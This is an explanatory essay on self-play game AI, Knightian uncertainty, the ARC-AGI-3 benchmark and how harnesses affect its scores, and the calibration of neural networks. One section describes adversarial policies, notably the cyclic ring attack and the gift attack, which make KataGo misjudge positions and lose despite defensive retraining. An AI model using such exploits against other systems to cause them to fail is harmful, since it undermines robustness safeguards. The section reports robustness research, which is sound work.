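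*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned without human games, starting from random play. Its single network outputs a list of move probabilities and a value, v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a value of 0.2 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning.

### Choosing which move to explore

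Before each move, AlphaGo Zero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulated line of play at a time. At every position along the line, it follows the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the simulations that have gone through that move. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus. P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and the total visits are summed over all moves from that position. The constant c determines how much the program explores. Because N is in the denominator, the bonus shrinks each time the search tries the move.

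Suppose only two moves are available, c is 1, and the search has run 100 simulations from the current position. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Move | P | Visits (N) | Average value (Q) | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, after 100 simulations | 60% | 80 | 0.20 | 0.074 | 0.274 |
| B, after 100 simulations | 40% | 20 | 0.10 | 0.190 | 0.290 |
| A, after 101 simulations | 60% | 80 | 0.20 | 0.074 | 0.274 |
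| B, after 101 simulations | 40% | 21 | 0.08 | 0.183 | 0.263 |

Move B's bonus is 0.40 × √100 / 21, or 0.190. B has the lower average, but the search tries it next because it has had only 20 visits. When the line reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the result in the average for every move along the way. In the example, the result is −0.32, which lowers B's average to 0.08, so the next simulation goes to A.

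After 1,600 simulations, the program normally plays the move with the most visits. Mathematicians had proved that an earlier version of this kind of search converges on perfect play as the number of simulations grows without limit. The theorem doesn't guarantee a good move after 1,600 simulations or any other fixed number.

### Self-play and the training loss

AlphaGo Zero plays both sides of each training game, using the search to choose every move. The computer stores each position with two pieces of information: the share of visits that the search gave to each move, written π, and the eventual result z, which is +1 if the player to move won and −1 if not. It then adjusts the network to reduce

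loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty for large adjustable numbers

where p is the network's probability for each move and the sum runs over all the moves. The first term penalises bad forecasts of the winner. It is the Brier score multiplied by four, because z and v run from −1 to +1 instead of from 0 to 1. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the search's visits.

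Suppose the network gave moves A and B probabilities of 60% and 40%, the search gave them 80% and 20% of its visits, and the network estimated v at 0.2 before the player went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second is 0.59, and it would fall to 0.50 if the network matched the search exactly. Training shifts the network towards the game's result and the search's visit percentages. Because the search usually picks better moves than the network does alone, the network improves by copying it, and the next search starts from a better network.

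AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first run, which took about three days, and 29 million in a second run of about 40 days. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then applied a simplified version, AlphaZero, to Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. They trained a separate network for each game but kept almost all the settings the same.

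| Program | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | Fan Hui, European champion | 5–0 |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles | 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | Leading professionals, online | 60–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days | The version that beat Lee Sedol | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, Go | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days | 60–40 |
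| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish, a champion program | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo, a champion program | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |

### What Go supplied

AlphaZero learned strategy for itself, but its designers gave it perfect knowledge of the rules. AlphaZero's method relies on several properties of Go, each of which supports a particular step.

| Property | Where the method uses it | What goes wrong without it |
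|---|---|---|
| Both players see the whole board | The search starts from the actual position | The program must guess the starting position, and the best move may depend on what the opponent knows |
| There is no chance | Each move leads to exactly one new position | The tree needs a branch for every chance event, weighted by its odds |
| The rules give a perfect simulator | The program computes every position in the tree | The search may plan for positions that cannot occur and miss ones that can |
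| Every game has a clear winner | The result z is the target for v | The first term of the loss has no reliable target |
| A computer can replay the game without limit | Self-play supplies millions of games | The network has too few independent examples |

The absence of chance is probably the least important of these. Backgammon has dice, yet Gerald Tesauro's program, built at IBM in the 1990s, reached expert level by playing against itself. The odds of each roll are known, so a program can average over the possible rolls. Knight called this kind of chance risk, and ordinary probability handles it well.

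The simulator matters much more. Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo Zero's network without search, so that it played its most probable move. It scored 3,055 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another, while the full program scored 5,185. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. Without a simulator, the program couldn't search, and the network wouldn't have the better moves that search finds to learn from.

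Replays matter because the method needs so many of them. If each game took an hour, as a delivery might, the 4.9 million games of the first run would take about 560 years. A fleet of robots could shorten that time, but it couldn't safely begin with random moves the way AlphaGo Zero did.

A game of Go has a clear winner, but outside games a measurable objective can be the wrong one. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to engage people. According to the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, racist insults turned out to be the best way to do that, and Microsoft withdrew Tay in less than a day.

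Later programs worked without some of these properties. Poker programs handled hidden cards, and DeepMind's MuZero learned its own model of a game instead of receiving the rules.

### The argument over what Go proved

Some press coverage in 2016 suggested that AI needed no more big breakthroughs. John Langford, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft, disagreed in *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*. He congratulated DeepMind but pointed out that Monte Carlo tree search was already known to work unusually well in Go. He doubted whether AlphaGo's algorithm would extend to board games where this kind of search works badly.

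Chess was such a game, because programs that used traditional Monte Carlo search had been much weaker than conventional ones. AlphaZero's defeat of Stockfish answered this doubt within two years.

Langford's broader criticism was about exploration. DeepMind had also trained a program on Atari video games, and he found its results unimpressive on about a quarter of them. He hypothesized that it explored only locally, by mostly taking the best action it knew and occasionally trying a random one. Suppose a maze has 20 junctions, each with two turnings, and a wrong turning sends the player back to the start. A player who turns at random gets through about once in a million attempts, while one who remembers which turnings failed needs at most 21 attempts.

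Theorists had proved in the 1990s and 2000s that systematic exploration can be exponentially more efficient. But their methods kept a table with an entry for each situation, which is impossible when there are far more situations than a program can store. Langford wanted the same efficiency from systems that generalise, and considered its absence only one of several significant gaps. His complaint clearly fits the "new results within the axioms" reading, since he wanted better algorithms and did not dispute probability theory.

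The machine learning researcher Filip Piekniewski made a more sweeping objection in *AI and the ludic fallacy* in November 2016, borrowing an idea from the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb. In the glossary of *The Black Swan*, Taleb defines the ludic fallacy as "basing studies of chance on the narrow world of games and dice". He adds that real life has a further layer of uncertainty about what the rules are.

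Piekniewski argued that AI researchers make this mistake with datasets as well as games. A dataset comes from reality, but a model that does well on it may have mastered only the dataset. He contrasted programs that could play Go with the clumsy robots at a 2015 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. He expected self-driving cars to end the excitement about AI, because "literally anything can happen in the middle of the road".

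Piekniewski overstated his case when he wrote that AI can deal only with things it has seen before. Almost every game of Go soon reaches a position that nobody has played, and AlphaGo handled such positions very well. But these positions are new arrangements of familiar stones under familiar rules, whereas a loose balloon on the pavement is a new kind of object. The fallacy is a good warning against inferring success at driving from success at Go. It doesn't show that driving needs new axioms of probability, and Piekniewski didn't ask for any. He wanted systems to learn the constant physics of the world instead of memorising unusual cases.

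By 2018 many researchers accepted that games were a special case. Domingos told Quanta Magazine that games are "a very, very unusual thing". Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot arms at Berkeley, said all the recent results came from settings researchers could simulate perfectly. Her own simulations could teach an arm basic physics, but they missed details of how surfaces touch, so the arm needed real practice to screw on a bottle cap. The article also gave protein folding as an example of a scientific problem that resembles a game. Chemists know its rules roughly well enough to calculate particular cases, but there are too many possible shapes to search through.

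Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, largely agreed with the critics about the facts. In a December 2018 interview with the news site VentureBeat, reposted in Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*, he said that board games are quite easy in some ways because "the transition model between states is ...". A transition model predicts what follows each action. He called the real world "much more tricky to figure out", which suggests that he saw the gap as a hard learning problem rather than a flaw in the theory of probability.

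### Gigerenzer's stable worlds

Gigerenzer turned the contrast into a general rule, the stable-world principle, in his 2022 book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*. The principle is that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, while human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. He cites flu forecasting, where he found that a simple rule did better than Google Flu Trends. His latest statement of the principle, in the undated notes to El Podcast's *Why AI Still Loses to Humans*, is that AI works well "where tomorrow is like yesterday". He adds that the world's instability limits progress, not just a shortage of computing power.

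In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) calls the obstacle in chess "intractability", to distinguish it from the uncertainty of launching a new product. AlphaGo dealt with intractability without finding perfect play, which fits Gigerenzer's view that optimisation is out of reach in such problems. But it used vast amounts of calculation instead of the simple rules of thumb he favours, and we can infer very little from its success about launching a new product.

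The stable-world principle is hard to test, because people often decide whether a domain is stable only after a system has succeeded or failed in it. The podcast notes group translation with chess as an area where AI works, yet nobody can list the sentences people will write next year, and languages keep gaining new words. Before translation programs became good, translation would have been a convincing example of an unstable domain.

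Gigerenzer made a riskier prediction about driving. In his 2022 book, he predicted that no car would ever drive itself everywhere without human help, and that cities would instead redesign their roads to suit the algorithms, for instance by banning human drivers from some highways. In a hostile review, the blogger performativebafflement objected that customers could already book a driverless car when Gigerenzer was writing. Those cars share ordinary streets with human drivers, which counts against the prediction about redesigned roads. But they operate only in selected areas, so the prediction about driving everywhere has not failed.

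A fairer test would measure stability beforehand. Researchers could train a simple model on one year's data, record how quickly its errors grow over the following years, and use that rate to predict where more complex systems will fail. Until somebody does this across many domains, the principle is a sensible caution but of little use for forecasting.

### Beating a superhuman program

A program that beats every human champion at Go can still lose to weak opponents, even though Go is about as stable as a domain can be. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a leading open-source program that learns by self-play. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that these opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, although human amateurs beat them easily.

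The most effective method was the cyclic attack. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo keeps rating its position as winning until it is too late to save the stones. One of the researchers, a skilled Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

More search did not remove the weakness. The attack could beat KataGo even when KataGo ran up to ten million simulations per move, about 6,000 times as many as AlphaGo Zero used in training.

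KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training, adding positions from the attacks to the program's training games. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers tested the results by training new attackers. A different trick, which they called the gift attack, won 91% of games against a defended network from December 2023 that ran 512 simulations per move. KataGo's developers added examples of that attack too, in February 2024. The researchers then adapted an earlier attacker to make a larger, oblong ring, and it won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even when the network ran 65,536 simulations per move.

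They also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture, but newly trained attackers beat those defences too. Adversarial training did help, since the new cyclic attack won less often than the original had against an undefended network. The researchers thought it might have narrowed the range of attacks that work.

Fixed rules did not protect KataGo because they determine which positions are possible, not which ones the program will meet. In self-play, both sides are copies of the same program, and neither has learned to steer the game towards a dangerous ring, so such positions are probably rare in training. If they made up one in ten million training positions, misjudging every one of them completely would raise the network's average squared error by at most 0.0000004, since the largest possible squared error on a single position is 4. An opponent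 who has found the weakness can cause a distribution shift by producing one of these positions in nearly every game.

The search corrects many of the network's mistakes, but it depends on the same network. Silver and colleagues suggested that AlphaZero's search works well partly because it averages many evaluations, so their errors tend to cancel out. This only happens if some evaluations are too high and others too low. If the network overrates every position that contains a threatened ring, the average will also be too high. If it gives the attacker's best replies a low probability, their exploration bonus is small and the search seldom examines them.

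None of this is evidence for new axioms, because the theory of two-player games already defines a strategy that no opponent can exploit, which is to choose the move whose worst possible outcome is best. Nobody can compute that strategy for Go. But the experiments also count against the idea that more data and computing power are always enough, because Go offers unlimited data and KataGo still lost to attackers that amateurs could beat. Its developers would need a limit on the program's worst error, which a low average error doesn't provide.

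## Games with hidden cards, unknown rules and changing rules, 2017 to 2026

Poker lacks two properties that made Go convenient, since the deck is shuffled and the players hide their cards. Everyone knows the odds of each card, so the shuffle causes little trouble. The hidden cards are harder to handle, because the right response to a bet depends on what the opponent probably holds, which depends on how he bets with each hand he might have. If a player bets only with strong cards, her bets soon reveal her hand, so she has to bluff sometimes, at a rate that no opponent can exploit.

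### Learning from regret

In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can beat any fixed choice. Regret matching, which the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000, finds a good mixture of choices by keeping a running total of the regret for each one. The regret for a choice is how much more the player would have scored by making it. Suppose a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If a player chooses rock and her opponent chooses paper, she scores −1. Paper would have tied, which is 1 better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 better. She adds 0 to the total for rock, 1 to paper and 2 to scissors, and in the next round she chooses each with probability proportional to its total.

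| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Next mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: her rock loses to paper | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2: her scissors loses to rock | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |

Totals below zero count as zero. If both players use the method, their mixtures keep shifting, but each player's average over all the rounds approaches one third for each choice, a mixture no opponent can beat in the long run.

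A hand of poker involves a sequence of decisions. In 2007, Martin Zinkevich and colleagues at the University of Alberta published counterfactual regret minimisation, which runs regret matching separately for each situation a player can distinguish. Holding a queen after the opponent has bet is one such situation, and it includes every deal that looks the same to the player.

A game with only a jack, a queen and a king shows the calculation. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and the first player may then bet another chip. Suppose he bets with every king and half of his jacks. If the second player has a queen and faces a bet, the first player has the king two times in three. If she calls, she loses 2 chips to a king and wins 2 from a jack, an average loss of 2/3 of a chip. If she folds, she loses 1. If she has always folded here, her regret for not calling is 1/3 of a chip.

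The algorithm multiplies this regret by the chance that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to the decision. She gets the queen one time in three and he then bets three times in four, so the weight is 1/4 and she adds 1/12 to the total for calling. The regret is called "counterfactual" because the weight ignores her own earlier choices, as if she had deliberately played to reach this point. This lets the algorithm keep learning about lines of play that she currently avoids. As she calls more, his bluffs lose money and he bluffs less. They reach a balance when he bets with a third of his jacks, because calling and folding then cost her the same.

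Zinkevich's group proved that a player's regret over the whole game cannot exceed the sum of the regrets at the separate decisions. Regret matching drives the average regret at each decision towards zero. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, the players' average strategies then approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing alone.

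This result bears on Knightian uncertainty. A poker player may have no sound basis for estimating how likely a stranger is to bluff often. An equilibrium strategy doesn't need that estimate, because it limits her losses against every opponent the rules allow. Michael Bowling's group at Alberta came very close to an equilibrium strategy for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes in 2015. Even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (a compulsory bet used as the unit of stakes) per hand from their program. KataGo's developers have no comparable limit on how badly their program can lose. But the poker guarantee covers only unknown behaviour within known rules, since the algorithm needs a list of every possible decision.

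### Libratus and Pluribus

In no-limit hold'em, players may bet any amount up to all their chips, and the two-player game has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, of Carnegie Mellon University, built Libratus to play it. The program first used counterfactual regret minimisation to solve a simplified game, which grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. During a match, it worked out its strategy for the rest of each hand in finer detail. Overnight, it computed responses to bet sizes that its opponents had used but the simplified game had left out.

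The poker program Libratus played four leading professionals in January 2017. Over 20 days and 120,000 hands, it won an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, for a total of about $1.77 million in chips. Libratus had left some legal bets out of its calculations to save computing time, and it could add them overnight when it needed them. The rules had already defined every legal bet, so these repairs did not solve the problem of handling possibilities that nobody had listed in advance.

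Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played six-player poker in 2019. The theory offers much less protection there, because with three or more players, someone who follows an equilibrium strategy can still lose if the others don't play their parts in the same equilibrium. In one experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time and won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. In another, five copies of Pluribus played against one professional at a time. Two professionals played 5,000 hands each, and Pluribus beat them by an average of 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5. Both margins are only about two standard errors, so the evidence is weaker than it was for Libratus. Still, a method that theorists had justified for two players worked well against strong opponents in a game where it had no such guarantee.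 This favours the "no new theory" reading, at least for games whose rules are known.

### Stratego and fog

A poker player has to consider at most 1,326 possible pairs of cards for each opponent. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to find and capture the other's flag. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an estimate of 10<sup>535</sup> possible game states. A search would have to allow for an enormous number of hidden arrangements at every turn.

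DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, does not use search. According to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it aims for an approximate Nash equilibrium through self-play alone. Plain self-play can cycle, as when a program learns paper to beat its own rock, then scissors to beat its own paper. DeepNash's training therefore penalises departures from a reference strategy, which lets the learning settle. The resulting strategy becomes the next reference, and the process repeats. DeepNash reached third place among the human players on Gravon, an online games platform, and won nearly every match against earlier Stratego programs.

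Samuel Sokota and colleagues overtook it in 2025 with Ataraxos, a program that combined self-play with search during the game. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a multiple-time world champion, by a wide margin and cost only a few thousand dollars to train.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a similar result for an online war game in which fog hides most of the map. The program learned only from wins and losses, in seven days on four graphics processors. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder, and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Training this quickly on so little hardware depended on a simulator that can produce over 40 million frames a second on one processor, and the lack of a simulator would be a much greater obstacle than hidden information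 has turned out to be.

### Learning the rules from play

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero the rules of each game. DeepMind's MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues described in 2019, had to learn the effects of its moves.

MuZero's network has three parts. The first turns the current position, or the last few screens of a video game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a proposed move, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward, such as points scored. The third takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, the same outputs as AlphaZero's network. To look five moves ahead, MuZero applies the second part five times, without computing the actual board positions.

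For training, the computer picks a position from a stored game and feeds the model the next five moves that the program played. After each move, it compares three predictions with the record: the reward with the points received, the value with how the game turned out, and the move probabilities with how often the search visited each move. The loss is the sum of these errors plus a small penalty for large adjustable numbers. The loss does not require the hidden state to resemble the board or screen, so the model can ignore scenery in a video game that doesn't affect the score or the best move.

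MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. But for its best Atari results it used 20 billion frames of each game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. MuZero needs so much practice partly because it can learn a rule only by seeing the rule's consequences. A person can read in a minute that a pawn may capture another pawn in passing, while MuZero has to encounter the situation often enough for its errors to change the network's parameters. Early in training, its search also relies on a poor model, so it learns from poor moves.

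EfficientZero, a 2021 descendant of MuZero, needed far less practice. It passed the median human score on a set of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. Both programs are still built on the assumption that a game's rules stay the same. Practice reduces epistemic uncertainty about fixed rules, but if a rule changes, the old experience becomes misleading, and MuZero's search will keep planning for the old rules until it has enough new examples.

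### When the rook moves like a bishop

In *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) called for researchers to test whether programs can adapt to rule changes with no warning, no earlier data and no simulator. They argued that only games requiring this could again teach researchers something about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they leave loosely defined.

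In their example, a chess program faces a random starting position and a rook that suddenly moves like a bishop or a king. Everything the program has learned about the value of positions may now be wrong. In a harsher version, a program trained on backgammon has to play checkers with the pieces that remain, although it has never seen checkers. They define a game of Knightian uncertainty as one in which the effects of moves, the rewards, and the available actions and observations are all "non-stationary functions that can change abruptly at any point".

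The definition doesn't quite capture Knight's idea. Suppose the players toss a coin before every turn to decide whether the rook will move like a bishop. The rules change abruptly, but everyone knows the alternatives and their odds, so this is risk. Samothrakis and colleagues add a more important condition after the definition, that the player doesn't know which games are possible.

They proposed two levels of test, in which a program sees only five to ten demonstration games of each new kind.

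| Training | Near test | Far test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | Random starting positions, other board sizes, new pieces | Poker and backgammon |
| Texas hold'em | Omaha and five-card draw | Chess or Go |
| *Mario Bros.* | New levels, challenges and power-ups | *Pac-Man* |
| A few simple video games | The same games with changes, such as new enemies | Unrelated video games |

They fitted two standard methods to a repeating pattern with a stretch missing from the training data, to illustrate why they expected current methods to fail. The average squared error was about 0.01 for both methods outside the gap, but 0.42 and 0.29 inside it, although a person would probably fill in the pattern easily. They noted that a program that searches for formulas would also succeed, but that the search takes impossibly long when there are many inputs.

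They concluded that the world has too many "unknown unknowns" for statistical reasoning to be the core of an AI system. They suggest abstraction, language and causal models as remedies and offer no alternative to the rules of probability, although their conclusion sounds like the "new axioms" reading.

Their far tests have also quickly become outdated. A large language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, which probably includes the rules of backgammon many times. Testing such a model on unfamiliar rules therefore requires inventing a game.

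### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, set up a small games studio to make original puzzle games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 of them, 110 of which the foundation keeps private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

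The designers excluded words, numbers and familiar symbols so that players could rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the notion that some things pursue goals. They also tested each game for novelty. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs, the games were probably too similar. The designers required that random key presses finish a level less than once in 10,000 attempts, but allowed some luck on the introductory levels.

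A system's score depends on how many actions it needs the first time it plays a game. For each level, the scorers divide the human baseline by the system's count and square the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25% for that level, and one that takes 40 scores about 6%. A system that beats the baseline gets limited extra credit. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking does not lower the score.

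The baseline comes from members of the public who had never seen the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. The slogan that humans solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

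The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March 2026 that the best of the first scores was 0.37%, with the second-best of the ten human players as the baseline. After the foundation revised the baseline and rescored the runs, the highest score was 0.50%. Within six months, the scores on the private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models had changed completely.

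| Month in 2026 | Model | Test software | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Standard | 0.50% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

### Two ways to remember a game

The last two rows differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game's screens to the model and the model's actions back to the game. Language models reason in private text before they answer. OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded this reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old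 material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted general settings of this kind if nobody had developed them for the benchmark and every customer could use them. He objected to harnesses that contain knowledge of the games. The foundation had good reason for this, because a harness that Duke University researchers built around a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

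The foundation later reported results from both kinds of test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, so every company's model runs under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer designed.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly criticised press reports for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, since the two models had used different harnesses. It also noted that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". But the headline goes too far, because both the model and its memory made a large difference. On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI's similar memory settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only to 38.3%, on public games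 that the designers made easier than the private ones.

With the adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers' attendance fee came to about $13 per game attempted.

Astra's notes help explain how it did this. It used a compact code of its own to record the objects, their positions and the rules it had inferred. In a separate test where it could run programs, it first wrote one to find a route through a maze with guards. It later added programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what it saw.

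This is one practical response to the balloon problem. Bayes' rule can't add a hypothesis to the list, but a system can detect that its predictions have failed and write a new hypothesis. This didn't require replacing the axioms of probability, but nobody supplied a theory of when the new hypothesis will be good, so engineers can judge it only by test results.

### Surprises that somebody designed

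These results are strong evidence against the claim that learning systems can handle only rules they have seen before. They also address part of Taleb's complaint about games, since the ARC-AGI-3 player is uncertain about the rules themselves. How much they show about truly unfamiliar situations depends on how new the games were to the models, which is hard to establish.

The foundation believes developers' training covered its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not they intended it. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own code numbers for colours, although the prompt didn't mention them. Developers could similarly train a model on thousands of imitation ARC-AGI-3 games without seeing any of the private ones.

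There is some evidence of such an effect in Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Its gain over its predecessor was much smaller there than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 worked out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a more unusual way. Ning thought this was consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained it on. The same comparison for Astra would be more informative than another high score on ARC-AGI-3, where 99.9% leaves almost no room for improvement.

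Even a completely new game from the studio is guaranteed to have a goal that ordinary people can reach in about 20 minutes, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A player can therefore learn a rule from a single experiment, and a wrong guess wastes only a few actions. The delivery robot has none of these guarantees, and it can't drive forward to see what a child at the kerb will do and then undo the move.

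ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and lack the open-endedness of the real world. The scoring also doesn't measure how confident the player is, which matters for the dispute over probability. A system that was 99% confident in a false rule, tried it and recovered would get the same score as one that had given the rule a 50% chance and taken the same number of actions. That difference hardly matters when mistakes do little harm, but a robot has to decide whether to stop without yet knowing if its guess is right.

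## Prediction when the data change, 2017 to 2026

A robot that has to decide whether to stop can use the probability that its image classifier gives to each label. That probability comes from a fixed formula. The network first calculates a score for each label, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax then turns the scores into percentages:

probability of a label = e<sup>its score</sup> / (the sum of e<sup>score</sup> over all the labels)

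Here e is about 2.718. If there are only two labels, and "box" scores 4 while "dog" scores 0, then e<sup>4</sup> is 54.6 and e<sup>0</sup> is 1, so "box" gets 54.6/(54.6 + 1), or 98%.

These percentages obey Kolmogorov's axioms, but that doesn't make them accurate. The formula always divides 100% among the listed labels, so a photograph of a balloon also gets a confident label if one score is well above the rest. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of −6 and −10 also give 98%. Even if low scores on both labels were a sign that the object was neither a box nor a dog, the formula would discard that information. Researchers have to check the 98% against many answers to find out whether it is calibrated.

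### Overconfidence and temperature

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) measured how closely confidence matched accuracy in networks that classified photographs and documents. The researchers sorted each network's answers into 15 bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the percentage of correct answers. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is the expected calibration error. Suppose a network is 95% confident about 600 photographs and gets 85% of them right, and is 60% confident about another 400 and gets 58% right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2, or 6.8 percentage points.

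In 2005, researchers found that neural networks were usually well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks. By 2017, neural networks were more accurate but much less well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, an old five-layer network had a calibration error of 4.9%. A newer network with 110 layers made fewer mistakes, but it was so overconfident that its calibration error was 16.5%.

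The loss function helps to explain this. For each photograph, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Even after the network classifies nearly all its training photographs correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. Raising p from 90% to 99% reduces the loss on a photograph from 0.105 to 0.010. On new photographs, some of the confident answers are wrong, and greater confidence in a wrong answer increases the loss. In one training run, the error rate on test photographs fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on them rose. Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks were more overconfident, although they didn't claim to have proved the cause.

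Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same number T before applying softmax. With T = 2, the scores of 4 and 0 become 2 and 0, and the network's confidence falls from 98% to 88%. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on photographs held back from training, which takes less than a second. The labels stay in the same order, so the network's accuracy doesn't change.

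Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction, with about 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of one, raised the error to 25.5% because it fitted chance features of the held-out photographs. Dozens of such corrections now exist, and *CalArena* (2026) compares them on calibration and any damage they do to the original predictions.

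Guo and colleagues fixed what looked like a deep fault in how networks represent uncertainty by adjusting a single number, which favours the view that machine learning doesn't need a new theory of probability. But they assumed that the training, held-out and test photographs all came from the same distribution.

### Calibration under shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested what happens without that assumption. They trained image classifiers on clean photographs, then tested them on photographs distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five levels of intensity. They also tested networks on newsgroup posts, online advertisements, bacterial DNA and rotated handwritten digits.

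Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the shift grew. Methods that were well calibrated on clean data usually weren't on shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well for small shifts but poorly for large ones. On the advertising data, where the researchers simulated shift by replacing some of the categories at random, temperature scaling gave slightly worse Brier scores than no correction.

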